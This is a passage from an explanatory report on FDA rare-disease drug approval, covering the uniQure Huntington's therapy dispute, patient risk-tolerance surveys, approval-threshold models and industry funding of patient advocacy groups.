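In 2025 the FDA authorised a gene-editing therapy within a week for a baby named KJ Muldoon. He was born in August 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, a liver disorder that lets poisonous ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half of affected babies. Doctors in Philadelphia designed the therapy in six months to correct his particular mutation. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, and he went home in June 2025.

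With only one patient, the doctors had no control group. They judged a liver biopsy too dangerous, so they could not measure how many cells the treatment had corrected. Their argument that it worked rests on what they knew about the mutation and on improvements that would have been surprising without treatment.

In November 2025 Prasad and Makary proposed a route to approval based on such cases, which they called the plausible mechanism pathway. Researchers must know which genetic fault causes the disease and how patients fare without treatment. The therapy must act on that fault, confirmed where possible, and patients must improve. A company that succeeds with several patients in a row could win approval for the method, even if each patient receives a slightly different product. Requiring consecutive successes stops a company from leaving out its failures. On 27 October 2026 the health department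 issued draft guidance on developing such therapies and seeking approval for them, according to HHS's *FDA and CMS Announce New Steps to Advance Gene Therapies* (2026).

### The quarrel over uniQure's Huntington's therapy

Prasad and Makary were much stricter with uniQure, a Dutch-American company with a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Surgeons deliver the treatment, AMT-130, into the brain in a single operation. It is meant to reduce production of huntingtin, the protein that damages brain cells in people with the disease.

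The American trial randomly assigned 16 patients to one of two doses and 10 to a sham operation (uniQure, 2026). Four of those 10 took the real treatment after about a year, so the trial could not compare the groups for long. Another 13 patients in Europe all received the therapy. In September 2025, uniQure reported that 12 high-dose patients had declined 75% more slowly over three years than similar people in Enroll-HD.

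Two months later, uniQure announced that the FDA no longer accepted this comparison as the main evidence for approval. In March 2026 it disclosed that the agency wanted a new randomised trial with sham surgery. HDBuzz's *The Road Ahead for uniQure* (2026) reported that patients were confused because the company had told them the FDA agreed with its approach. An unnamed senior FDA official then told reporters that the agency had made no such promise and called AMT-130 a "failed product".

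The official's scientific case was stronger than the language used to make it. Huntington's varies from patient to patient, and people who have just had brain surgery badly want to believe it worked. The Enroll-HD patients, who formed the external comparison group, had no such hope because they had not been treated. Pharmaceutical Executive's *uniQure and FDA Clash Over Regulatory Decision for Huntington’s Disease Therapy* (2026) also reports that after one year the treated patients had done no better than those who had the sham operation, although they already seemed to be doing better than the external group. The apparent benefit might therefore have come from hope, or from the kind of patient who joins a trial.

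This evidence against the drug is also weak. The external group lost 1.39 points in three years on the study's main scale, or just under half a point a year if the decline was steady. Even a perfect drug could produce only a small difference in the first year, and with ten people in the sham group the trial could easily have missed it.

The two sides also disagreed about what a sham operation would involve. UniQure's chief medical officer, Walid Abi-Saab, said patients would spend up to 12 hours under anaesthetic and have a shallow hole drilled in the skull. The FDA official answered that the agency had asked only for anaesthesia and "one to three nicks" in the scalp, according to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*. The procedure the official described is less alarming, but it would still mean anaesthetising seriously ill people for no medical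 benefit to them.

Huntington's patients and families protested. Prasad left the FDA on 30 April and Makary resigned in May. In June the agency agreed that an application for accelerated approval could rest mainly on three-year results from the 12 high-dose patients, the same results it had rejected in March. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, called this another U-turn after the two men's exits. UniQure's shares rose by nearly 80%, according to European Biotechnology's *FDA opens path for uniQure’s Huntington’s gene therapy filing*.

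In late September, after applying, uniQure (2026) published further results. They compare high-dose patients with Enroll-HD on the main scale.

| Follow-up | Treated patients | External group | Slower decline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 15 | Updated | 80% | 0.005 |
| Four years | 12 | Updated | 44% | 0.144 |
| Four years | 12 | Earlier version | 54% | 0.041 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By four years, 53% of the data for the updated external group were missing. UniQure argues that the people who dropped out were declining faster, so the group looked healthier than it should have. That is plausible, and decline on a separate scale of everyday function was still 61% slower at four years. But the company went back to the earlier group only after seeing the results.

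HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the FDA has accepted the application and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. It may hold an advisory meeting first. UniQure is preparing a confirmatory trial of about 200 people, a third of whom will receive standard care. The trial will address the concern that treated and untreated patients were different to begin with, but not the placebo effect, the FDA's other main objection in March, because patients on standard care will know they have not had the operation.

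### The framework of October 2026

FDA leaders met 15 rare-disease advocates in the same month as the uniQure reversal. In their account of the meeting, they wrote that people had sometimes taken "regulatory flexibility" to mean lower standards. They now prefer to call their approach "tailored" and insist that "we are not lowering the bar".

On 14 October the FDA (2026) launched the Rare Disease Framework Initiative, which is meant to match the evidence the agency requires to each disease, type of product and number of patients. A public meeting followed on 28 October, and the agency says 75 members of the rare-disease community gave their views. Diamantas promised to bring patients' experience into reviews earlier and to encourage reviewers to consult specialists in each disease. So far the initiative has produced a white paper and a list of aims, but no rules that would let a company like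 uniQure know what to expect.

Doctors for America, a physicians' organisation that takes no money from drug companies, could not get a speaking slot and published its comments instead (Doctors for America, 2026). It accepts flexibility in how researchers generate evidence, but not "in whether a drug must be shown to work". It asks the FDA to explain publicly when it departs from an earlier agreement on a trial's design, to publish complete review records, and to call advisory committees routinely when the evidence is uncertain. Committees would make decisions more open, but not necessarily stricter. The FDA's advisers changed their minds about AMX0035 within six months, and in 2023 they narrowly backed Elevidys.

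Both the doctors and the patient groups want consistency, but the FDA is poorly placed to provide it. Diamantas is leaving after about six months in charge. In November the White House withdrew its nomination of Heidi Overton as permanent commissioner, and Gardner reports that some analysts now expect the agency to have only acting heads for the rest of President Trump's term. The biologics centre, which will decide on AMT-130, has had at least three leaders since March 2025. Families who benefited from the June reversal have no guarantee against another. *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients*, an opinion article by Cover (2026), blames such reversals for stalling treatments.

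### Whether method and standard can be separated

The distinction that Doctors for America draws works well for some diseases. An early trial of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, was unconventional, with only 15 infants and no placebo, but its proof was as good as a large trial could give. All 15 infants were alive at 20 months without permanent help to breathe, compared with 8% of infants in earlier records. Even if those records were badly misleading and half of such infants would have done that well untreated, the chance of all 15 doing so would be only about 1 in 33,000.

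When a drug's apparent effect is modest, bias in the comparison can account for it. Suppose a useless drug is tested against an external group that does worse than the trial patients for some unrelated reason. If this bias is as large as the typical chance error in the result (one standard error), the probability that the drug passes the usual test rises from 2.5% to 17%. If the bias is twice as large, the probability is 52%. The FDA could therefore approve many more useless drugs without changing its threshold. Adding people to the external group would not help, because that reduces chance error but not bias.

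AMT-130 falls in this range. At three years, the treated patients were 1.12 points better off than the external group. The p-value implies that a bias of about a third of a point would make the result miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nobody knows whether hope and selection could produce a bias that large in Huntington's disease. At four years, swapping one version of the external group for another changed the conclusion. In a case like this, choosing a method also means deciding how sure the FDA needs to be.

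Some unconventional designs avoid the problem because they keep random assignment. In a randomised withdrawal trial, for example, every patient takes the drug at first, and researchers then randomly switch some to a placebo to see whether they get worse. This design suits a drug whose effects wear off, but not a gene therapy. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* describes broad support for flexible designs in comments to the FDA, and a few commenters thought the agency was too attached to randomised trials.

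The earlier disputes were only partly about unusual methods. AMX0035 had an ordinary placebo-controlled trial, and the FDA acted on one small, borderline result. With eteplirsen, it accepted a rise in dystrophin that its own reviewers thought too small to matter. It extended Elevidys to patients the main trial had left out. Each time, the agency accepted more doubt about whether the drug worked. Officials who called this flexibility about evidence made it harder for families to see that choice.

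Accepting more uncertainty can still be right, because a regulator that demands equal certainty for every disease will reject most modestly useful drugs for very rare ones. Those diseases have too few patients to prove the benefit. Patient groups would have a stronger case if they argued openly for a lower standard in particular diseases. The FDA could then say how much uncertainty it was accepting and how soon a trial would resolve it.

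## How much risk patients accept for earlier treatment

The FDA justifies some of its flexibility by pointing out that patients and caregivers will accept less certainty to get a drug sooner. Public hearings are a poor test of that, because they attract the people with the strongest feelings. Researchers have therefore surveyed patients and parents about the risks and delays they would accept.

### How researchers measure risk tolerance

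In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differ in benefit, harm and waiting time. Researchers then find the set of weights for these features that best predicts people's choices. They use these weights to infer how much people value a year of life without asking them directly.

The weights have no natural unit, but the ratio of two weights has a practical meaning. Maximum acceptable risk is the value of a benefit divided by the disvalue of each added percentage point of risk. If a benefit is worth 1.2 and each added point of death risk takes away 0.15, the average respondent would accept up to 1.2 / 0.15 = 8 points of risk to get the benefit. At 5 points, the treatment is worth 0.45 more than going without, and the usual statistical model predicts that 61% of people would take it. At 8 points it predicts an even split, and at 10 points it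 predicts that 43% would take it. The maximum is the risk at which the average person is undecided, and many people's own limits are higher or lower.

In a simpler method, called the threshold technique, researchers describe one treatment and keep raising its risk until the person refuses it. This method needs fewer people, so it is useful for rare diseases.

### What Duchenne families would risk

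Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, the Duchenne group, was early to use such surveys. Peay, Hollin and colleagues (2014), in *A Community-Engaged Approach to Quantifying Caregiver Preferences for the Benefits and Risks*, studied the views of people caring for someone with the disease. *How a patient advocacy group developed the first proposed draft guidance document* reports that the group's survey of more than 100 caregivers informed the FDA's own assessments. Caregivers would accept a risk of serious side effects from a drug that slowed muscle weakness, even if it did not lengthen life.

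In a later survey, *Patients’ and caregivers’ maximum acceptable risk of death for non-curative gene therapy* (2021), Peay, Fischer and colleagues questioned 285 caregivers and 35 adults with Duchenne in the spring of 2018. Respondents imagined a gene therapy that would not cure the disease but would keep muscles, heart and lungs working better, for at least ten years in most people. The researchers asked them whether they would accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying within a week of the infusion. If they said yes, the researchers raised the risk to 10, then 20, then 200 in 2,000.

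On average, respondents would accept a 3.5% risk of death if the treatment were available now. They would accept 4.4% in the last year of walking well, and 6.3% in the last year that the patient could lift a hand to the mouth. For a newborn, caregivers would accept only 2.1%, and about a third of them would accept no risk of death. About 35% of respondents would accept a risk of 10% or more in the last year of arm movement.

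Some of this caution arose because patients might be able to have gene therapy only once, and some families wanted to save that chance for a better product. *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* reports interviews with 17 parents and six adult patients, most of whom preferred to wait until the patient was about to lose an ability he valued. Paquin, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Priorities when deciding on participation in early-phase gene therapy trials*, asked 274 caregivers and patients what mattered most in deciding whether to join a trial. Better muscle function ranked first, keeping later treatments open also ranked high, and the risk of death ranked near the middle. The chance of getting a placebo was among their lowest priorities, although placebos had been one of the AIDS activists' main grievances.

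Caregivers and adult patients gave similar answers in the 2018 survey, but it included only 35 patients and could have missed a sizeable difference. The caregivers were answering for boys who were not surveyed themselves. Most of these boys could still walk, while most of the adult patients used wheelchairs.

*Re-evaluating acceptable risk of death from gene therapy* (Peay, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the survey in 2023 with 263 people in the United States, Britain and other countries. The average risk of death they would accept had barely changed, ranging from 2.4% for newborns to 5.4% for patients in their last year of arm movement. The survey took place before the deaths linked to Elevidys, so it cannot show how families reacted to them.

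In the 2018 survey, patients who could not walk, and their caregivers, accepted 1.8 percentage points more risk than the others. The FDA later removed its approval of Elevidys for patients who cannot walk. The survey doesn't show that this decision overrode patients' wishes, because their answers were based on about ten years of benefit, which no trial of Elevidys had shown. If a family would accept a 3.5% risk for the full benefit but thinks there is only a one in five chance of getting it, the highest risk it accepts should fall to about 0.7%.

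Solid Biosciences and Pfizer, which were both developing gene therapies for Duchenne, supported the 2018 survey, and some of their employees were co-authors. Both companies stood to gain if families seemed willing to take large risks, though that does not make the answers wrong. The respondents came from Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's own registry, and families who join a registry may be keener on new treatments than those who do not.

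### People with cancer who would rather wait

People with experience of cancer were more willing to wait for treatment than the FDA's reasoning implies. *Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit* (Forrest, Lagarde and colleagues, 2024) reports a discrete-choice experiment with 870 Americans. About a fifth had had cancer, and the rest had a relative or close friend who had. They imagined having an incurable cancer and chose between drugs that might add one to five months of life. The drugs differed in how soon they would be available and in how strong the evidence was that slowing the cancer's growth would lengthen life.

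On average, respondents would wait almost 22 months for a drug with strong evidence rather than take one with none. Measuring survival typically adds only about 11 months to a trial, so Forrest and colleagues conclude that the FDA may sometimes underestimate patients' willingness to wait. Respondents gave no significant weight to how well a drug slowed the cancer, the kind of surrogate the FDA often relies on to grant accelerated approval.

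In the survey, people who already had "some evidence" would wait only about five months for strong evidence, but getting it takes 11 months. The law requires a surrogate used for accelerated approval to be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, which sounds closer to some evidence than to none. The survey therefore supports waiting when the surrogate is poor and approving early when it is fairly reliable.

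Waiting nearly two years for a drug that adds at most five months of life is also odd, since a patient with a year to live would die before it arrived. The researchers left out choices in which the wait exceeded the patient's life expectancy, so the longest waits appeared only in scenarios where the patient had years left. Respondents minded delay more when they imagined having less time to live. Some may also have answered as citizens deciding which drugs deserve approval rather than as patients deciding what to take. Only 75% gave the same answer when asked the same question twice.

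Respondents earning less than $40,000 a year would wait about 18 months for strong evidence, compared with 26 months for those earning at least $80,000. The margins of error overlap, but the difference is in some tension with Peter Staley's argument that poorer patients had the most to gain from waiting for proof. Staley may still have been right about what would benefit these patients, even if they preferred a shorter wait.

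*Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held in 2025 with 30 American women with breast cancer, which had spread in 13 of them. The women accepted uncertainty most readily when a patient had no other treatment or the drug promised a dramatic improvement. When good alternatives existed, they generally wanted more proof. One said she was "not going to sit around for 6 months" for more data. A few suggested giving unproven drugs to willing patients without approving them for everyone, which is roughly what expanded access does. The National Breast Cancer Coalition, which had sided with the FDA in the dispute over bevacizumab, helped recruit the women, and two of its staff were co-authors. The recruitment notices did not mention the FDA or drug approval, which reduced the risk of attracting people who already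 agreed with the coalition.

Patients who already have a treatment that works can be very cautious about switching to a new one. Gaucher disease type 1 is an inherited disorder that damages the liver, spleen and bones, and regular infusions control it well in most people. In *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy, 80% of respondents with Gaucher always chose their current treatment when researchers varied the risk of mild side effects, and 42% said they would accept no such risk.

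There is less evidence of this kind on ALS, although its patient groups have campaigned especially hard for early approval. *A Systematic Review of Attributes Influencing Preferences for Treatments and Interventions* found that people with the disease valued ease of use, independence and safety, among other things. It recommends discrete-choice experiments to find out how patients would trade these against each other.

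### How the question affects the answer

Survey designers can unintentionally change people's answers through their choice of wording. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of surviving five years but carried a risk of immediate death. When the researchers described the outcomes as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same outcomes as chances of death. The Duchenne survey stated the risk of death but also reminded people that the other 1,999 patients would not die in that week, which may have made the risk easier to accept.

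The Duchenne survey's estimates also depend on which risks it offered. It offered none between 1% and 10%, so someone who accepted 1% and refused 10% might have had a limit of 2% or 9%. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate limits within that range, and all of their averages fall there. The finding that tolerance for risk rises as the disease advances is more reliable than any particular figure, because the interviews supported it too.

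Results also depend on whom researchers ask. In *Patient and General Population Preferences Regarding the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, men with advanced prostate cancer gave an extra year of life a weight of 1.20, and men from the general population gave it 0.59. If both groups disliked risk equally, at 0.15 per point, the patients would accept 8 points of risk for the extra year and the other men about 4. But the patients spent twice as long on the questionnaire. People who answer more carefully tend to produce larger weights for everything, so part of the gap may come from how carefully each group answered.

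### Setting the test by the disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo's model can turn such judgements into a rule for approving drugs. It sets a trial's tolerance for false positives by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They estimated both harms from American health statistics rather than surveys.

They scored the harm of missing a good drug from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. For each disease they added the year's deaths to a measure of disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or had died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They counted side effects as the harm of approving a useless drug, and scored that harm at 0.07 for every disease. They assumed that a drug entering the trial had an even chance of working.

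The regulator should approve a drug when refusing it would cause more expected harm than approving it. If a pancreatic cancer drug has probability *p* of working, given the trial results, the expected harm is 0.71 × *p* from refusing it and 0.07 × (1 − *p*) from approving it, so it should be approved when *p* is above about 9%. A prostate cancer drug needs a nearly 60% chance of working. The model also sets the size of the trial. A larger trial makes wrong decisions less likely, but it delays good drugs and exposes more volunteers to bad ones.

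| Disease | Harm of missing a good drug | Best false-positive rate | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.4% | 2,374 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Drug trials customarily allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass, whatever the disease. In a 2019 paper, Leah Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated that the best rate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

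In the model, the lenient 27.9% rate for pancreatic cancer requires a trial of more than 2,000 volunteers, about 9% of the model's estimate of Americans with the disease. Campaigners who want approval after a trial of a few dozen people cannot rely on that rate alone.

### Objections to the model

The results depend heavily on rough estimates. The model sets a stricter test than the customary one for breast cancer because its score averages over all women with the disease, most of whom survive. The women who testified for bevacizumab had advanced disease, and their outlook was much closer to that of pancreatic cancer patients. The model also treats every drug's side effects as equally bad, although a harsh chemotherapy can do far more damage than a mild pill.

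The assumption that half of all drugs work matters even more. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best false-positive rate would be 51.2%, so a useless drug would pass more often than not. If only 30% worked, which is closer to the share of drugs that pass Phase 3, the same formula gives about 11%. That is still more than four times the customary rate, so the formula still supports leniency in pancreatic cancer, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

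Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that patient groups could sit on a board and estimate the harm of each error. Discrete-choice experiments could supply those estimates. The board would only give advice, partly to stop any one party from manipulating the system.

Companies would also respond to a more lenient test. Lo told Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017) that approving more therapies for desperate patients would encourage companies to develop more innovative ones. But a lenient test would also make it more profitable to test drugs that don't work. In the model's pancreatic cancer trial, raising the false-positive rate from 2.5% to 27.9% raises a working drug's chance of approval from 81% to 99%. Suppose the trial costs $100 million and approval is worth $500 million. A company testing a useless drug could expect $12.5 million in revenue at the 2.5% rate, and would lose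 money. At the 27.9% rate, it could expect about $140 million. More companies would then test drugs they doubted, a smaller share of candidates would work, and the best test under the model would be stricter.

The model also assumes that the regulator decides the size of the trial, but in practice the company pays for it and has its own aims. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, treat research as a costly attempt to persuade whoever grants approval. On that view, a company has little reason to keep testing once it has done enough to win approval, so a lower standard could mean less research as well as more approvals. Lopomo, Ridley and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Conditional Drug Approval*, find that it can be best to approve even an unpromising drug provisionally, but for only some patients. The company can then earn some revenue early and still has a reason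 to finish its trials.

### Risk to oneself and risk to others

A survey of preferences can show that patients differ widely in how much risk they would accept, but not whether a drug works or how people would behave when the decision was real. For most drugs, a regulator can accommodate these differences. If the FDA approves a risky gene therapy, parents who would accept a 10% chance of death can choose it, and those who would accept none can refuse.

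The surveys asked people how much danger they would accept for themselves or their own child from one treatment, in return for a benefit to the same person. They did not ask about a risk that fell on everyone, which nobody could refuse. A father who would accept a 3.5% risk of death for his son has not said that he would impose it on other people's children, who would gain nothing from the treatment. His answer therefore does not show how much danger from advanced AI he would accept for faster cures. A survey on that question would have to describe a risk shared with people who had not agreed to it, and a benefit that might never reach his son.

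## Whom patient groups represent and who funds them

Researchers can survey patients directly, but legislators and regulators mostly hear from organisations that claim to speak for patients. Crompton reports in *Who truly represents the patient perspective?* that a growing number of patient and cancer groups now consider the idea of "patient representation" flawed. It is often unclear who chose these organisations to speak, and most take money from companies that sell treatments.

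### Three ways to speak for patients

An organisation can claim to represent patients because they authorised it to, because its leaders resemble them, or because it serves their interests. *Who represents me?*, a study of patient and family councils, traces these distinctions to the political theorist Hannah Pitkin. An organisation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, just as a good guardian can serve a child's interests without being authorised by the child or resembling the child.

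When parents of children with a rare disease run a small foundation in their spare time, the families who join authorise it loosely, since they can leave if they dislike what it does. *Representation in participatory health care decision‐making* describes this kind of accountability, in which supporters show approval by donating or signing petitions and disapproval by stopping. Families who never joined have no such control. The leaders closely resemble other parents, but the patients are the children. Parents and children usually want the same thing, though a parent who cannot bear to lose a child may accept a treatment that the child would refuse.

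A large disease charity may have many thousands of donors, but patients rarely elect its board. One complaint, published on KevinMD (2014), a website for doctors' and patients' opinions, was that such organisations seldom require patients to fill policy-making, membership or staff positions. Professional staff can lose touch with the people they speak for, but they are better than most volunteers at reading a trial report or drafting a bill. A large charity's best claim is therefore that it serves patients' interests. That claim is hard to check because patients disagree about their interests, and some, such as people with advanced dementia, cannot tell a charity when it has misjudged them.

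A company-backed coalition gets its authority from the organisations that join it and the company that funds it. Its speakers can still closely resemble the patients they represent, because the company can find sincere patients who want its drug and pay their fares to a hearing. Some people interviewed for *The relevance of different trust models for representation in patient organizations* thought a representative must have the disease, but resemblance is also the easiest kind of representation for a company to buy. The coalition will serve patients well if the drug works, but probably less well when the company sets the drug's price.

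### Who is missing

Someone who will fall ill in ten years has no reason to join a patient group today, but has much to gain from trials that show which drugs work. People harmed by a drug may be few and scattered, and a group that campaigned for the drug has little reason to look for them. Campaigners often invoke people who died waiting for a treatment, but nobody can ask them whether they would have taken it. Some people are too ill to organise, or too busy caring for someone who is ill.

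These absences bias the debate in different directions. If future patients and people harmed by drugs were represented, patient groups would probably be more cautious. Those who died waiting might have made the groups more impatient, and the very ill might do the same, since the Duchenne surveys found that tolerance for risk rose as the disease advanced.

Regulators can seek views from a wider range of living patients. Britain's medicines regulator published a plan on 5 November to "broaden the range of voices we hear from", according to Bone (2026), in *Medicines regulator wants to diversify patient voice under four-year plan*. But future patients cannot attend a meeting, so other people have to look after their interests.

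### How much companies give

Two American studies from 2017 give the best overview of patient groups' funding. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of very large organisations. Susannah Rose, a bioethicist at the Cleveland Clinic, and colleagues surveyed the leaders of 439 randomly selected groups and received 289 replies. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* reports their main results.

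| | McCoy and colleagues | Rose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 104 of the largest | 289 of all sizes |
| Yearly revenue | At least $7.5 million | Median of nearly $300,000 |
| Took industry money | At least 83% | 67% of those that answered |
| Share of budget | At least 10% in 11 of the 59 groups that published amounts | More than half in 12% of funded groups |

Most groups take company money, but only about 8% of all responding groups in the Rose survey got more than half their income from industry. Cleveland Clinic (2017) called the amounts "generally modest".

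Industry funding can be a large sum even when it is a modest share of a group's income. At least 23 of the 59 large organisations that published amounts received $1 million or more a year from industry. If a grant worth 10% of a charity's budget pays for its whole policy department, the charity will think hard before risking it. Companies also have influence through the groups' boards. McCoy and colleagues found that 36% of the 104 organisations had a current industry executive on the board, and in 12% an executive held a leading position such as chair.

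*Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a review of research from several countries, also found that most groups in Europe do not depend on industry, although a few in Britain do. In Denmark and Sweden, a handful of companies provide much of the money. International umbrella organisations depend more on industry. According to *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*, industry supplied two-thirds of the European Patients' Forum's funding in 2022 and 98% of the funding of the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations.

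Outsiders often cannot find out how much a group receives. Of the 104 large American organisations, 88% named donors, but only 5% published exact amounts and 10% explained how they used individual donations. Smaller groups may disclose even less. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study that compared the drug company Eli Lilly's grant register with the recipients' websites. Only a quarter of the groups disclosed the funding, and none gave the amount. American law requires companies to report payments to doctors but not to patient groups. McCoy and colleagues want a law that would make companies report payments to patient groups too, as French law already does.

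People active in industry-funded organisations also sit on the FDA's advisory committees, which normally include one patient representative and one consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings at which these committees voted between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of the two representatives was active in an organisation that took drug company money that year. At 11%, the organisation took money from the company whose drug the committee was judging. The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group with no published donors had none.

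Representatives often did not mention these ties at the meeting. FDA rules require members to report them privately, but the relevant section takes up only about 2% of the form and has no explicit question about patient organisations. Two votes rarely decide the outcome, but they could have when the advisers split seven to six over eteplirsen.

### Whether money changes positions

Only 8% of the leaders in the Rose survey felt pressure to conform to the interests of corporate donors. That is somewhat reassuring, but people are poor judges of what influences them, and companies don't need to pressure groups that already agree with them.

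Comparing the positions of funded and unfunded groups is more informative. A paper that ProPublica covered in January 2017 examined 158 organisations that commented on a draft federal guideline for prescribing opioids. Most of them, including medical societies as well as patient groups, supported the guideline, but opposition was significantly more common among those funded by opioid makers than among those with no industry funding. A later study led by McCoy found that speakers at FDA meetings about painkillers and anaesthetics were much more likely to favour approval if they had ties to the company seeking it.

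Neither study shows that funding changed any group's position. Suppose 60 of 100 patient groups favour a looser standard of evidence and 40 oppose it. Companies fund 50 of the 60 supporters and 10 of the 40 opponents, and no group changes its position. Of the funded groups, 83% would then favour the looser standard, compared with 25% of the unfunded ones. The whole gap would come from the companies' choice of whom to fund.

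Company funding can distort the debate even when every patient group is sincere. A group with a company grant can hire lobbyists and bring patients to Washington, while a group that disagrees with the company may have to rely on volunteers. Legislators then hear the funded group's views more often.

The National Alliance on Mental Illness, a large American charity, shows how hard it is to tell whether a patient group's position reflects its funders' interests or its members' concerns. The drug industry was its main funder, and it opposed strong warnings that antidepressants could cause suicide. Critics saw a connection, but families who had watched a relative refuse treatment had their own reasons to fear that a frightening label would put people off treatment.

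Drug prices might be more revealing, because patients and companies plainly want different things there. The Lown Institute's *The Hidden Hand* argues that many well-known groups seem unable or unwilling to take positions on prices that might anger their funders. But silence is weak evidence of funders' influence, because a disease charity may have other priorities. Funding also does not always prevent criticism; the Alzheimer's Association attacked the price of aducanumab while taking money from its maker.

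Funded groups also oppose their funders on other issues. In 2016 NORD, the rare-disease organisation, was one of 217 patient groups that backed the 21st Century Cures Act, which The Intercept (2016) criticised for loosening the FDA's standards. NORD took industry money but later opposed both right to try and the Promising Pathway Act. A better study would follow the same groups before and after they gained or lost a large grant. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to think money affects some groups' positions, but nobody can say how many.

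### The campaign for flibanserin

Flibanserin, a daily pill for women distressed by low sexual desire, began as a failed antidepressant from the German company Boehringer Ingelheim. In 2010 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously against it, and Boehringer gave up. Sprout Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, bought the drug and reapplied, but the FDA refused it again in 2013 because the benefit was small and the drug could cause sleepiness, low blood pressure and fainting.

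The next year a campaign called Even the Score accused the agency of sexism. Sprout and two other companies developing treatments for women's sexual problems helped pay for it, and about two dozen women's and health organisations joined. The campaign's main claim was that men had 26 approved drugs for sexual dysfunction and women had none. The 26 included drugs that help men get erections and many brands of testosterone, but none was approved to treat low desire in men. The FDA denied any bias, but several congresswomen took up the cause and about 60,000 people signed a petition.

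Sprout applied a third time in early 2015, with new studies of how flibanserin affected driving and interacted with other medicines, but no new trial of whether it worked. Three earlier trials, with about 2,400 women in total, had each lasted 24 weeks. Women typically began with two or three satisfying sexual experiences a month, and flibanserin added 0.5 to 1 more a month than a placebo did. In the first two trials, women also rated their desire in a daily diary, and those ratings improved no more with the drug than with the placebo. The third trial replaced the diary with a questionnaire about the past month, on which the drug did slightly better than the placebo.

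At the hearing in June 2015, women described the damage that lost desire had done to their marriages. The advisers voted 18 to 6 to approve flibanserin, all 18 on condition that the FDA restrict how doctors and pharmacies supplied it. Many had reservations about its modest benefit but thought women needed a treatment. The FDA approved it that August, with a strong warning not to drink alcohol while taking it. Sprout had tested the drug with alcohol in 25 people, only two of them women.

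Two days later, the drug company Valeant agreed to buy Sprout for about $1 billion. It priced flibanserin at about $800 a month, and doctors wrote only a few hundred prescriptions in the first weeks. In 2017 Valeant gave the business back to Sprout's former shareholders in exchange for a share of future sales. In a 2016 analysis, Loes Jaspers and colleagues pooled eight studies of 5,914 women and estimated that the drug led to half an extra satisfying sexual experience a month. They rated the evidence as very poor.

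After further studies, the FDA relaxed the drug's alcohol warning in 2019, so that women could take the pill two hours after one or two drinks. In December 2025 the agency extended the approval to women under 65 who had been through the menopause.

We can't tell how much the campaign influenced the FDA. The evidence of benefit was the same in 2015 as in 2013, which suggests that something else changed officials' minds, possibly the new safety studies. The women who testified were patients with a real complaint, and about 10 percentage points more women reported a meaningful improvement on the drug than on the placebo. But Even the Score's argument about fairness was irrelevant to whether flibanserin worked. If men did have more drugs, developing better ones for women would have been a better response than accepting weaker evidence for this one.

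### Groups that refuse company money

The National Women's Health Network, founded by activists in 1975, takes no money from drug companies. It opposed flibanserin and argued that the problem was the drug rather than sexism. Breast Cancer Action, founded in San Francisco in 1990 by women with the disease, decided in 1998 to refuse donations from companies that profit from cancer or contribute to it. Both groups supported the FDA when it withdrew bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer.

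Few big patient organisations have a policy of refusing industry money. Only one of the 104 in McCoy and colleagues' study stated that it accepted none. Groups that refuse it must rely on members, foundations and small donors, so they usually stay small.

Funded groups reply that company money pays for helplines, conferences and patient registries that nobody else will fund. They also say that patients and companies both want new treatments, and that clear rules can protect a group's independence. In the Rose survey, 82% of leaders agreed that conflicts of interest were relevant to patient groups, and most of their organisations had a written policy. But McCoy and colleagues found that only 12% of large groups published a policy on conflicts between the organisation and its donors. The case for taking company money is strong when it funds a helpline, but much weaker when it funds a campaign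 to approve the donor's own drug.

Refusing drug company money removes one reason to doubt a patient group's motives, but it does not make the group representative of patients. The women who testified for bevacizumab had not authorised Breast Cancer Action to speak for them. A group that distrusts drug companies may also attract members who already share that view. A group's financial independence is most useful to a regulator that wants to hear arguments a drug's maker would never fund.

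### Patients' votes at the European Medicines Agency

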